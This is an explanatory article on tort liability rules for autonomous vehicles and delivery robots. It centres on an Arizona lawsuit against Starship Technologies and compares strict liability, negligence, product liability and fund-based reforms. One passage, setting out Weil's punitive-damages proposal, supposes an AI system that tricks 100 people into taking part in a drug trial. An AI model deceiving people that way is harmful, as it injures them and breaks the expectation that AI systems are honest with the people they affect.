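# Strict liability for harm caused by autonomous vehicles and robots

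## The question and the rules on offer

Strict liability for autonomous vehicles and robots is a proposed rule of tort law, the part of civil law under which injured people claim compensation. It would make a company pay for any injury its machine caused, even if everyone involved had taken all reasonable care. The proposal covers autonomous physical AI systems, meaning machines that sense their surroundings and move or act on them without a person directing each action, such as driverless taxis and sidewalk delivery robots. By default, an injured person in the United States today must prove either that someone was careless (negligence) or that the machine had a defect (product liability). American courts keep strict liability mainly for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, and have not so far put driverless cars or robots in that class.

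A case in Arizona shows how much the choice of rule can matter. News outlets reported in July 2026 that Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University in Tempe, had sued Starship Technologies, which makes and runs six-wheeled food delivery robots. Perez was 73 when the accident happened on September 22, 2023. According to her account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), a Starship robot crossed in front of her near the entrance to a campus garage, then reversed without warning as she tried to walk behind it, hitting her lower leg and knocking her down.

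The first public account came from a police report that the news site 404 Media obtained in 2024. According to the site's article *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, the robot began to drive off, then reversed toward Perez again while she was still on the ground. A Starship employee asked the police for her details so that he could send the company's insurance information and "promo codes" for the delivery service. The officer noted a cut on her arm. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that, according to her lawsuit, doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture.

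Perez is suing Starship and an unnamed remote operator for negligence and strict product liability. She says the robot's software and sensors were defective, and that Starship was using the campus as a testing ground. She also says the operator either failed to step in or steered the robot backward into her. Starship answers that Perez's own negligence, her pre-existing injuries and a third party caused the harm, and that she has the burden of proof (Carey, 2026, *Can You Believe It?*).

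Such encounters will probably become more common. Starship began delivering on campuses in 2019 and reached 67 of them before it announced a shift to grocery delivery in May 2026, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). Its rival Avride is taking over 21 of those campuses. At Ohio State University, 125 Avride robots made nearly 235,000 deliveries in the 2025–26 academic year. If such robots injured one person per million deliveries (an invented rate), that campus would see about one injury every four years.

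Some of those injuries would happen even if the makers had tested the robots well, the staff had supervised them properly and the pedestrians had looked where they were going. Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care. Much of the disagreement over liability rules is about who should bear it.

### What Perez would have to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Perez must show that Starship, or someone Starship is legally responsible for, owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her injury. Few people would dispute that a company owes some care to the pedestrians around its robots, so the parties are likely to disagree mainly about what reasonable care required. Perhaps Starship should have tested the reversing software longer before using it near people, or had the robot stop when it could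 no longer detect someone close by. Her lawyers have to identify such a precaution and persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have taken it.

Arizona's rules on delivery robots help her less than they first seem to. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator*, a company may run such a robot only if a human agent is "capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over it. This wording is weaker than the duty of active monitoring that some press accounts describe. A company could argue that it complied as long as an operator was able to watch the robot, even if nobody was watching at the moment of the accident. The same section makes the company the robot's operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic laws", which leaves open who pays for an injury.

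If the remote operator was careless, Perez does not need to show that Starship itself did anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the negligence of an employee acting within the scope of the job. The rule usually does not cover independent contractors, so a firm that hires another company to supervise its robots may not be liable in this way. Unlike an employer, a car owner is not ordinarily liable for a borrower's careless driving, although some states, including New York, have changed this by statute.

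Vicarious liability always rests on some person's fault. If the software alone put the robot into reverse, there may be no careless employee at the scene, and Perez would have to look for fault among the people who designed the robot, tested it or decided to put it on the campus.

Strict liability would let her skip that search, because it makes a person or company liable for harm their activity causes, even if they took all reasonable care. Perez would have to persuade a judge that running delivery robots is an abnormally dangerous activity, meaning an uncommon one that stays highly risky even when people carry it out with reasonable care. She would then need to prove only that the robot caused her injury. The July reports mention no such claim, and it would be hard to win. Even if the judge accepted it, Starship could still argue, as a company can under any of these rules, that the injury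 existed before the accident.

The residual risk therefore falls on different parties under the two rules. If Starship took every reasonable precaution and the robot still knocked Perez down, under negligence she would bear any loss her insurance didn't cover, while under strict liability Starship would bear the loss.

Product liability, the other half of her suit, is the liability of makers and sellers for harm that results from a defect in a product. Arizona law recognizes three types of defect, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona noted in 2025:

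- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a rear sensor that left the factory with a loose connector.
- A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, which every unit shares, such as software that lets a robot reverse without checking behind it.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction, such as a failure to tell garage staff that a passing robot may suddenly back up.

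A plaintiff can lose on one type of defect claim and proceed with another. Fortune (2025) reported that in a Florida suit over a death involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, Judge Beth Bloom threw out the manufacturing claim in June 2025 but let the family take other claims to a jury. Most disputes over autonomous machines are likely to concern design, because a robot that runs its software exactly as the engineers wrote it has no manufacturing defect, however badly it behaves.

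### Why strict product liability is not fully strict

Lawyers call much of product liability "strict", and in one sense it is. Most American courts built it on section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, which courts often follow but which is not itself law. Section 402A, as adopted in Arizona and reproduced in vLex's *Ultimate User, Consumer, or Bystander*, makes a seller liable for a defective product even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". The Arizona law firm JSH advises in *Products Liability* (2025) that the plaintiff does not need to prove fault. For example, a careful manufacturer that sells one defective sensor has to pay for the harm that sensor causes.

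But the plaintiff does need to prove the defect, and that can take up most of the case. The Arizona Supreme Court confirmed this on July 7, 2026, in a dispute that has some bearing on Perez's. Shawn and Tanya Maywald were on a state highway in 2019 when the driver of an oncoming Toyota 4Runner fell asleep, drifted over the center line and hit them. They sued Toyota because the 4Runner had no lane departure warning, a system that alerts a drifting driver. Writing for a unanimous court in *Maywald v. Toyota*, Justice Beene (2026) held that a plaintiff must show that the product was defective, that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous, and that the defect caused the injury. The Maywalds did not meet the first requirement. The court found that a car without the warning system was still safe for ordinary use, and that a driver asleep at the wheel is not using a car in the ordinary way.

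The Arizona court in Beene kept these requirements separate because, without them, a jury could treat any product that injures someone as defective. Strict liability would then become "absolute liability", under which proving that the product caused the injury is enough. Supporters of strict liability for robots want something close to this, but the court treated it as the outcome that product liability law has to avoid.

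Arizona courts have two tests for whether a defect makes a product unreasonably dangerous. Under the consumer expectation test, the jury considers whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The court cautioned that this test often works poorly for design claims because consumers may not know how safe a product could be. They seem especially unlikely to know this about a kind of robot most people have never owned. Under the risk/benefit analysis, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its usefulness, considering factors such as how likely and how serious an injury is, and whether the maker could remove the danger without impairing the product or making it too expensive.

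Many other American courts also weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and a good number of them expect the plaintiff to propose a reasonable alternative design. The Arizona Supreme Court (2026) differed on that point, explaining in its summary of the ruling that juries are to weigh the product as the maker designed and sold it, and not simply compare it with a version that has more safety features.

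In either form, this is close to the judgment a jury makes in a negligence case about whether a precaution was worth its cost. Formally, the judgment is about the product rather than the conduct of the people behind it. This can affect what evidence the plaintiff needs, but she must still show that the design was bad, so someone hurt by a well-designed robot loses under product liability, just as someone hurt by a careful company loses under negligence.

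*Maywald* both helps and hurts Perez. The ruling relied heavily on the driver's own duty to stay awake and keep in lane, and a delivery robot has no driver on board who could have that duty. A robot that backs into a pedestrian during an ordinary delivery also looks much more like a product that is unsafe in normal use than the 4Runner did. But Perez cannot establish a defect just by pointing to a better sensor that Starship could have bought, because the court repeated earlier Arizona rulings that the availability of another safety device does not in itself make a product defective.

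### Whom to sue

Perez has also had to decide whom to sue, which is a separate question from what she must prove. An accident with an autonomous machine can involve at least five possible defendants, though one company may fill several of these roles. The claims below are the usual ones under current American law.

| Possible defendant | Role | Usual claims |
|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Writes and updates the software that controls the machine | Design defect; negligence in development or testing |
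| Manufacturer | Builds the machine, often with other firms' parts | Manufacturing, design or warning defect; negligence |
| Fleet operator | Runs the machines from day to day | Negligence in upkeep or supervision; vicarious liability for employees |
| Owner | Holds title to the machine, and may have no other part in its use | Negligence in upkeep or lending; vicarious liability under some state statutes |
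| Remote assistant | Watches the machine from a distance, and may steer it | Negligence |

Starship both makes and runs its robots, which simplifies Perez's case but may also give the company an argument. Section 402A applies to a person who "sells" a product, and a firm that keeps its robots and sells deliveries can argue that it never put the robots on the market. Many courts have extended the section to companies that lease out products, so the argument may well fail. If it succeeds, a plaintiff who has also pleaded negligence still has some protection.

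Other companies divide the work. Robot.com has a seven-year agreement to deliver on campuses where the food service company Sodexo runs the dining, and students at many universities order through the Grubhub app. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a cyclist in New Jersey who says a robot hit him plans to sue both Uber and the robot's maker. The law can rule out some defendants. In Arizona, a person does not become a delivery robot's operator merely by ordering a delivery or dispatching the robot. Because Perez was at work when the robot hit her, workers' compensation would generally replace a suit against her employer.

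Leaving someone out of the lawsuit can reduce what Perez recovers, because defendants in Arizona generally pay only for their own percentage of the fault. If a jury blames part of the accident on the third party that Starship has in mind, Perez will not collect that part from Starship. A company that runs delivery robots in the state must carry at least $100,000 in liability cover, according to Counsel Stack's *Arizona Statutes § 28-1228*, and a spinal fracture with lasting effects could cost more than that.

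People who favor strict liability still have to decide who should be liable. Suppose a college buys ten robots from a manufacturer and runs them itself, and one of them breaks a visitor's leg. The visitor's case could be equally easy against the manufacturer or the college, since under strict liability it would be enough to prove that the robot caused the injury. But the manufacturer can redesign every robot it makes, while the college can only decide where and when to use its ten. Some reformers would make the companies that develop and deploy the machines strictly liable. Others would choose the keeper, the person or firm that owns or runs a machine and controls its use.

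### Scope and the four positions

The debate concerns civil claims for injury and property damage from civilian machines. Military weapons, criminal prosecutions and regulators' fines raise separate problems. Driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot are a borderline case because a person in the car remains responsible for the driving. They matter here only where a lawsuit over one bears on driverless machines. Most of the argument has been within American tort law. European and British lawmakers have gone further in some respects, which makes their choices a useful comparison.

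Four positions compete:

- Strict liability for the companies: the firms that develop and deploy the machines pay for the injuries the machines cause, without proof of fault or defect.
- Negligence: a company pays only if the victim shows that someone failed to take reasonable care.
- Product liability: makers and sellers pay if the victim shows a defect in the machine, including its software.
- Strict liability for the keeper, backed by insurance: whoever owns or runs the machine pays regardless of fault, through a policy that the law obliges them to hold.

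## The case for strict liability on the companies

Supporters of strict liability for the companies agree that someone like Trudy Perez should not have to prove carelessness or a defect, but they disagree about how to change the law. Some want judges to extend the category of abnormally dangerous activities to AI. Others favor enterprise liability, under which a business pays for all injuries arising from its operations as a cost of doing business. Most supporters of enterprise liability want Congress to enact it, though one early version would have the courts adopt it.

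### Treating AI as abnormally dangerous

In *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, the law professor Renee Henson (2024) argues that some uses of AI belong in the same legal class as blasting. Henson compares AI to nuclear power because the creators of both have admitted that their inventions could do enormous harm and that they do not fully understand them. In a negligence case, the plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the danger. Strict liability removes this requirement, which is very hard to meet when even a system's makers cannot predict what it will do.

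Her claim is narrower than her title suggests. She would apply strict liability only where AI injures a person or damages land or belongings, and only to tools whose use could count as abnormally dangerous. Her main example is a widely used health-care algorithm that selected patients for extra care and favored White patients over Black ones. She thinks its use arguably passes the six-factor test for abnormally dangerous activities in the Restatement (Second) of Torts. She would still rewrite that test for AI, giving weight to the makers' inability to foresee harm and dropping the factors on whether the activity is in common use and whether it suits its location. Dropping the common-use factor would matter a great deal for driverless cars, which may one day be as common as other cars.

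Henson pairs strict liability with an insurance scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the federal law on nuclear accidents. Under the Act, each nuclear operator buys its own policy, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, every licensed operator pays a share of the rest, up to a limit. After a serious accident, the operators give up their defenses, so victims only have to prove that the accident caused their loss. In return, the Act caps the industry's liability. Henson expects a similar bargain to compensate people quickly while letting AI companies grow.

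The law professor Gabriel Weil also wants strict liability but thinks this bargain is a bad one for AI. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) focuses on the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, and above all on catastrophes, such as a system helping terrorists build a bioweapon. A cap would leave the public bearing the largest losses from such catastrophes. He would instead add punitive damages in cases that could easily have gone much worse. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial tricks 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, and each victim would receive $20 million on top of their own loss. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their systems' capabilities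 are, and would rather have legislatures make these changes than wait for judges.

Little of this applies to a delivery robot. An insurer could pay for even a very bad accident on a sidewalk, so there is no uninsurable catastrophe for punitive damages to reflect. But one of Weil's arguments in *Your AI Breaks It?* still applies. After a collision, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court hearing Perez's negligence claim would similarly look at the reversing software and the remote operator, and would be less likely to examine whether the robots should have been on the campus at all. Strict liability also makes the company pay for the consequences of the decision to put them there.

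An obvious difficulty with this route is that the machines may not be especially dangerous. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, supports strict liability for some driverless-car accidents but refuses to base it on abnormal danger, because driverless cars are likely to be far less hazardous than the cars they replace. Weil concedes a similar difficulty even for frontier AI. He writes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous "would represent a substantial doctrinal innovation", and that courts applying the existing rules mechanically would probably not do it. He argues that the extension would still serve the purpose of the category, provided judges accept that advanced AI remains highly risky even when its developers take reasonable care. Henson argues that unpredictability is itself a reason for strict liability. That argument seems stronger for systems whose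 worst failures nobody has yet seen than for a taxi fleet with a long crash record, from which an insurer can estimate next year's injuries fairly well.

Desai argued in a November 2026 newspaper piece, *Strict liability*, that the rule would move the risk from the public to the companies hoping to profit from AI.

### Accidents nobody can explain

Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks existing law can handle most driverless-car accidents, including many whose cause nobody finds. For example, engineers never identified a specific defect behind reports that some Toyota cars were accelerating by themselves. But an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in one such case, and Toyota then moved to settle about 400 injury claims. A great many complaints had common features, so it was reasonable to infer that something was wrong with the cars.

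Claims over rare, one-off failures are harder to win. Vladeck imagines a Mrs. Arnold who darts in front of a driverless car. The car is programmed to avoid hitting people at all costs, so it should swerve into a wall or brake as hard as it can, but it brakes gently and hits her. She has no manufacturing claim, because every part worked as its maker intended. She would need expensive experts to show a design defect, and the jury might find the car's response sensible, since it slowed down and kept its passenger safe.

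He proposes that courts impose strict liability in cases like this, where it would be unreasonable to blame the car's design or manufacture. He argues that leaving a blameless person with the loss is unfair, and that the companies can spread the cost by raising prices slightly. Strict liability would also save the expense of a search for fault that is unlikely to succeed. He adds that a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an unpredictable one.

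The sensors and driving software may come from firms other than the carmaker, so Vladeck would make all the companies that contributed to the car jointly liable. Mrs. Arnold could then recover damages without showing whose component had failed. Vladeck adapts this from "common enterprise" liability, under which courts hold related companies responsible for one another's wrongdoing. He admits that this is a large departure from the doctrine, because these companies need not be related and none of them has done anything wrong.

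The proposal covers only accidents that nobody can fairly blame on a defect, so the parties would first have to argue about whether there was one. Perez, for example, alleges a defect, so she would be in an ordinary product liability case unless that claim failed. Arguing over the defect would bring back much of the expense that Vladeck hopes to avoid.

### Replacing lawsuits with a fund

Two other scholars would stop asking about defects altogether. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, take workers' compensation as their model. In that system, which American states adopted about a century ago, employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault and employees give up the right to sue them. Their version for cars, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, would work as follows:

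1. Congress passes a national law that takes effect once 25% of registered vehicles can drive themselves without a person standing ready to take over. Abraham and Rabin call the figure a placeholder. Until then, negligence and product liability continue to apply.
2. Manufacturers of these vehicles pay into a federal fund. At first each pays according to its market share, and later according to how often and how badly its vehicles injure people.
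3. An injured passenger, pedestrian or cyclist files a claim with the vehicle owner's auto insurer, which passes it to the fund for a commission. The claimant has to show only that the injury arose out of the vehicle's operation.
4. The fund pays all medical expenses apart from small deductibles and co-payments, up to $1 million in lost wages, and up to $500,000 for pain and suffering from lasting injuries, according to a fixed schedule. If the victim dies, the heirs receive up to $1 million.
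5. If the fund refuses a claim or pays only part of it, an administrative law judge decides the dispute, and the federal courts can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds.

Suppose a driverless car hits a young engineer, who runs up $300,000 in hospital bills and loses $1.4 million in future wages. The fund would pay nearly all the bills, $1 million of the wages and a scheduled sum for any lasting injury, leaving $400,000 of lost wages uncovered. Abraham and Rabin acknowledge this gap and suggest that car buyers could pay extra for higher limits, perhaps up to $10 million, covering anyone hurt in an accident with the car.

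In exchange, victims would lose their injury claims against the manufacturer and its suppliers, even if the brakes had failed. They could still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct, where state law allows it, and could sue an outsider who caused the crash, such as a hacker. People would rely on their own insurance for property damage.

The scheme would not take effect for a long time, because more than 60 million of the well over 250 million vehicles registered in the United States would first have to drive themselves. It would also not help Perez, because it covers cars and not sidewalk robots. Abraham and Rabin think it would be unfair to put driverless cars under a separate regime while such cars cause a small share of accidents and their problems are still hard to foresee.

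In *When Cars are the Drivers* (2018), a review of the proposal on the site Jotwell, the tort scholar Ellen Bublick admires its practicality but doubts that it avoids the old problem of causation. Crashes also result from rain, road design and, increasingly, the behavior of other connected vehicles, so someone will have to decide when to attribute an accident to the automated car. Abraham and Rabin answer that the manufacturer should usually pay even if something else contributed. If one car crashes because another car's communication system failed, the maker of the first car would still compensate the people riding in it, which gives the maker a reason to find ways to cope with other vehicles' failures.

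That answer works well for bad weather and faulty signals, but less well for pedestrians. Abraham and Rabin would exclude someone who stepped directly in front of a car, because in their view the injury did not really arise from the car's operation. Mrs. Arnold, for whom Vladeck designed his rule, might therefore receive nothing. Abraham and Rabin expect such exclusions to be rare, but the fund would have reason to argue for them, and those disputes would be about the victim's conduct, much as they are in lawsuits today.

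### When a company should insure the public

Abraham has since written about AI more generally. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that the law should govern different uses of AI by different rules, with negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation each having a place. Kyle Logue, also a law professor, offers a way of telling where enterprise liability belongs. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, a paper from March 2026, sets three conditions:

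- The company can reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else, and will respond to the threat of paying.
- Consumers will not respond in the same way. They misjudge risks, and their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for using a dangerous product.
- The residual risk is one that insurers can cover, because accidents happen to people separately and not to everyone at once.

Logue concludes that driverless cars, robots and medical AI meet all three conditions, but that financial-advice AI fails the third, because a market crash hits every client at the same time. The second condition seems even easier to meet for bystanders than for consumers. Perez did not choose to use a robot, so a higher insurance premium could hardly have led her to choose a safer one. The third condition is a little harder to meet than it looks, because a faulty update sent to an entire fleet could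 injure many people on the same day, which is closer to a market crash than to a run of ordinary accidents.

Logue's proposed statute also follows workers' compensation. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, an agency would decide claims, and victims would receive benefits set by a schedule for both financial losses and harms such as pain. Federal law would displace state tort claims for the injuries it covered. The idea grew out of a proposal Logue published through the Cato Institute in 2019, which would have made carmakers pay for accidents involving all new cars, including those with human drivers, but probably only for economic losses.

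Logue suggests that courts, not only Congress, could move toward enterprise liability, one kind of case at a time, holding back where the three conditions are not met. The main criticism, which Geistfeld (2026) develops in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, is that many victims already have health insurance, so a company that insures them too is charging its customers for duplicate protection. One reply follows from Logue's second condition. A health insurer that charges everyone the same regardless of which machines they use gives nobody a reason to choose safer ones.

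### Arguments from fairness

These proposals rely heavily on incentives and insurance, but many people would favor strict liability even if it prevented no accidents, because they think it is fair. In the best-known version of this view, the legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people should receive compensation when someone exposes them to a risk greater than, and different in kind from, any they impose in return. Two drivers who pass on a highway endanger each other about equally, so neither treats the other unfairly merely by driving. But a delivery robot can break a pedestrian's leg, while the pedestrian poses little danger to the company that owns the robot.

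The newer Restatement (Third) of Torts gives a similar reason for not imposing strict liability on ordinary driving. Many people drive, so they impose the risks on one another. This reasoning may not extend to driverless taxis, even if they become very common. If three companies ran every car in a city, most residents would be exposed to the risk without creating any of it. But a pedestrian who is safer among driverless taxis than among human drivers may find it hard to call the new risk unfair. Fletcher's argument therefore looks stronger for machines that add a danger, such as robots on a previously quiet sidewalk, than for machines that replace a greater one.

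A related argument is that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the harm it causes. The Restatement (Second) said that a dangerous enterprise should "pay its way". Starship earns money from its deliveries and students get their lunch, but Perez, a passer-by, got nothing from the trip that injured her. The argument is less clear for driverless cars, because pedestrians also benefit if the cars prevent accidents.

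Both ideas are among the Restatement's reasons for strict liability. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) lists six: better incentives to take care, better incentives to limit the activity, nonreciprocal risk, nonreciprocal benefit, the fact that the defendant alone caused the harm, and the community's sense of fairness. Simons rejects the argument from sole causation but finds the others plausible. He objects that they are "too robust" for the narrow rules they are meant to support, which cover little beyond animals and a few activities such as blasting. Someone who accepts these reasons should probably accept strict liability in many more situations.

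This helps supporters of strict liability for robots because it suggests that extending the rule would follow the law's existing principles. But the Restatement also says that each strict liability rule has its own history, which can matter as much as logic, so a judge could accept every reason on the list and still decline to extend the rule. Simons' point also applies well beyond robots. If his reasoning is right, a court that used it against Starship would have to explain why it should not apply to bicycle couriers as well.

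Strict liability makes people pay even when they have acted reasonably, so lawyers who see tort law as a way of righting wrongs have struggled to explain it. In *Just Strict Liability* (2022), the law professor Cristina Carmody Tilley argues that the defendant in these cases has done something wrong. In her view, people owe one another human care, which involves noticing others, understanding what they are likely to do, and adjusting to avoid hurting them. Someone who hands that job to something incapable of such care, whether dynamite or an algorithm, has treated the people nearby as unworthy of it, even if the machine is efficient and usually safe. Tilley would apply strict liability where AI replaces the driver, but keep negligence where it merely assists a driver, who can still give that care.

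This gives courts a fairly simple distinction to apply, and it explains why a company might owe compensation even for a machine that performs better than a person. But an injured pedestrian might reasonably prefer a machine that avoids hitting people to a human who cares about them but hits them. The argument could also cover much familiar equipment, such as the automatic elevators that replaced human operators. Tilley would limit it by community acceptance, which would presumably exempt elevators but might also exempt driverless cars once people are used to them.

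### Who pays, how much, and whether victims can sue

The five detailed proposals would put someone like Perez in quite different positions.

| Proposal | Who pays | Limit on payment | Can the victim still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henson | AI companies, through two layers of insurance | Cap on the companies' liability | Yes |
| Weil | Frontier AI developers and deployers, with compulsory insurance | None, and punitive damages may be added | Yes |
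| Vladeck | Carmaker and component suppliers, jointly | None proposed | Yes |
| Abraham and Rabin | Makers of driverless cars, through a fund | Ceilings on wages, pain and death benefits | Only for punitive damages, or against outsiders |
| Logue | Manufacturers and deployers | Scheduled benefits | No state tort claim for covered injuries |

Vladeck worries that a carmaker could not recover anything from a sensor's supplier without proving that the sensor was defective, so the supplier would have too little reason to improve it. Abraham and Rabin think the companies can solve this themselves by agreeing in advance how to share the cost or by adjusting the price of the part. If they are right, the victim needs only one company to claim from, and it should be the one whose name is on the car.

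Weil and Abraham and Rabin disagree about caps because they differ on what liability is for. Weil says a cap makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims, whereas his is to make developers take account of the worst that could happen. Abraham and Rabin also want to encourage safety, but they see caps as part of the trade-off for ending lawsuits. They would also limit compensation for lost wages because every buyer would pay for the benefits through the price of the car, so unlimited wage cover would make people on low incomes subsidize those on high ones.

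The right to sue is worth less to victims if much of the money goes to lawyers. Abraham and Rabin cite a RAND study from the 1980s that found legal fees took 45 cents of every dollar spent on auto cases, and a later one that estimated a true no-fault system would use about seven cents. They also expect that if victims could choose between the fund and a lawsuit, the parties would spend much of their time fighting over which one applied. Vladeck prefers to keep the courts, noting that the no-fault insurance laws of the 1970s and 1980s did not cut costs as their supporters had hoped. Abraham and Rabin reply that those laws dealt with human drivers and were little like their own scheme.

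## The case for negligence

Negligence law already applies to robot companies, and its defenders think carelessness should remain the usual basis for liability. They accept that some injured people will therefore get nothing from the company. They also think tort law has long coped with new machines and that the proposed replacements are harder to justify than they seem.

### One rule for very different machines

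Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, gives three reasons why courts should not impose strict liability on AI across the board.

His first argument is that AI activities differ too much for one rule to suit them all. An AI-enabled treadmill is far less risky than an AI demolition robot. Under negligence, nobody has to classify machines as dangerous or ordinary in advance, because the care the law requires rises with the danger. A reasonable company would fence off a demolition robot and keep someone by the stop button, but few people would expect that for a treadmill.

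This is a good argument against a single rule for all AI, but few supporters of strict liability want one. Abraham and Rabin's fund covers only driverless cars, and Logue's proposal covers only uses of AI that meet three conditions. The variety of AI can also be a reason to mix rules. Abraham and Sharkey observe that over the centuries the common law has moved from many different rules toward a single standard of care, and they think AI calls for a return to more varied rules.

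Henderson's second argument is that existing doctrines adapt. Juries apply negligence and product liability to the facts of each case, and courts have long used both for harms from new technologies. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) looks at inventions from the printing press to the elevator to ChatGPT and finds that people first marvel at them, then fear them, then legislate. He argues that the resulting statutes tend to protect established firms and are hard to update. Defenders of existing law also expect fault to be easier to prove than critics suppose, partly because modern machines keep detailed records of their accidents (Casey 2020, *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*).

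Not all of the history of tort law supports negligence, though, since workers' compensation and strict product liability both departed from it. Someone could accept that the common law adapts well and still expect it to adapt by making robot companies strictly liable.

The third argument is that no current theory of tort law could justify one system for AI and another for everything else. Suppose a bicycle courier and a delivery robot each knock down a pedestrian on the same corner, and both delivery companies have taken every reasonable precaution. If strict liability applied only to AI, the robot's victim would recover damages and the courier's would not, even though their injuries were the same. Simons' criticism of the Restatement supports Henderson on this point.

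Tilley's distinction between relying on a person's care and handing the job to a machine is the most direct challenge to this claim, because it would justify treating the courier company and the robot company differently. Readers who find the distinction convincing have little reason to accept Henderson's third argument, but those who think a victim is owed the same whether a person or a machine hit them should probably accept it.

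Henderson does not expect negligence and product liability to cover everything. He wants legislatures to write specific statutes for AI that could cause a catastrophe, and he expects insurance to compensate most people whose injuries are nobody's legal fault. A pedestrian knocked over by a well-designed and well-run robot would therefore depend on insurance, quite possibly their own policy.

### General-purpose models and the robots that use them

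In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) offers what he calls a "qualified defense" of negligence. His subject is foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. He contrasts them with narrow models, which do one kind of job, such as driving a car or diagnosing diseases.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because it is broad. Product liability generally depends on someone selling or distributing a product, but a developer can also cause harm by using a risky model inside its own offices or by failing to stop thieves from copying it. The duty to take reasonable care covers all of these cases. He also thinks juries applying negligence can give weight to a model's benefits to third parties, benefits that stricter rules might lead developers to withhold.

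He qualifies the defense in three ways:

- Negligence law rarely compensates purely financial or emotional harm, so he would have courts extend the developer's duty of care. This matters less for robots, whose victims usually have physical injuries.
- Proving carelessness can be expensive, so he would let a jury infer it when a model has clearly malfunctioned.
- The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, so he also wants regulators to oversee models before anyone is hurt.

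Little of this applies to a robotaxi whose software only drives. The taxi company has one activity, which it carries on in public, and a court can identify that activity and who is responsible for it.

Ramakrishnan's argument becomes more relevant when a robot runs on a general-purpose model. Suppose a company builds a household humanoid around a model that another firm released for free, and the humanoid spills hot oil on a dinner guest. The guest might struggle to bring a product liability claim against the model's developer, which sold nothing and did not choose to put its model in a kitchen. She could still claim that the developer was negligent in releasing the model without testing how it controls a robot's arms, or without warning people not to use it for that. But she could also sue the humanoid's manufacturer, the more obvious defendant, so the breadth of negligence matters less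 to her than it would to someone harmed by a stolen model.

Ramakrishnan also largely leaves aside what the company and the victim owe each other as a matter of fairness, partly because the risk of something like a biological catastrophe may be so large that preventing it matters more. Accidents with household and sidewalk robots involve no such risk, so the fairness arguments for strict liability still need an answer in those cases.

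### The company's care or the machine's driving

When a person drives badly, a jury judges the driver. When software drives badly, the jury could judge either the company or the software.

Under a company standard, the jury asks whether the firm took reasonable care in building, testing, releasing and monitoring the machine. This is ordinary negligence law, and most lawyers would now frame a claim against a robot company this way. Under a driver standard, the jury compares what the machine did with what a competent person would have done, and the company pays if the machine did worse.

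*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues that the law discourages automation by treating machines more harshly than people, because a person who causes an accident is liable only for negligence, while the supplier of a machine is probably strictly liable. (Design defect cases show that this liability is less strict than it sounds.) Abbott proposes a driver standard for suppliers that can show their machines are safer than a reasonable person. Such a supplier would be liable only if the jury found the machine's act, rather than its design, negligent.

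In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) would apply a driver standard without that condition. Widen, a law professor, and Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, want state legislatures to create a legal fiction, the "computer driver". In Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a computer driver is negligent whenever it fails to "imitate or exceed" the care of an attentive and unimpaired human driver, and the manufacturer would be responsible. Treating the software as a driver would also keep accident liability under state control. If the law treated the software as equipment, the states might lose that control to the federal government.

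Supporters of a negligence approach mainly want to make routine claims cheap. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), a blog post by Koopman, argues that product liability should keep its usual role but should not be the only remedy for everyday crashes. For example, if a driverless car ran a red light and hit someone, the victim would not need an engineer to find the flaw in the code. American courts commonly treat an unexcused breach of a traffic law as negligence in itself, and they could do the same for a computer driver.

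The two standards can lead to different results. Suppose a robotaxi is traveling at 25 miles per hour when a child steps out from behind a parked car 60 feet ahead. A recent software update has increased the time the taxi takes to start braking from half a second to a full second. The figures below are invented but realistic, and they assume every vehicle brakes equally hard.

| Driver | Speed | Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the child |
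|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive human | 25 mph | 1.5 seconds | 84 feet | 23 mph |
| Robotaxi after the update | 25 mph | 1 second | 66 feet | 11 mph |
| Robotaxi before the update | 25 mph | 0.5 seconds | 48 feet | Stops in time |
| Human who had already slowed down | 15 mph | 1.5 seconds | 44 feet | Stops in time |

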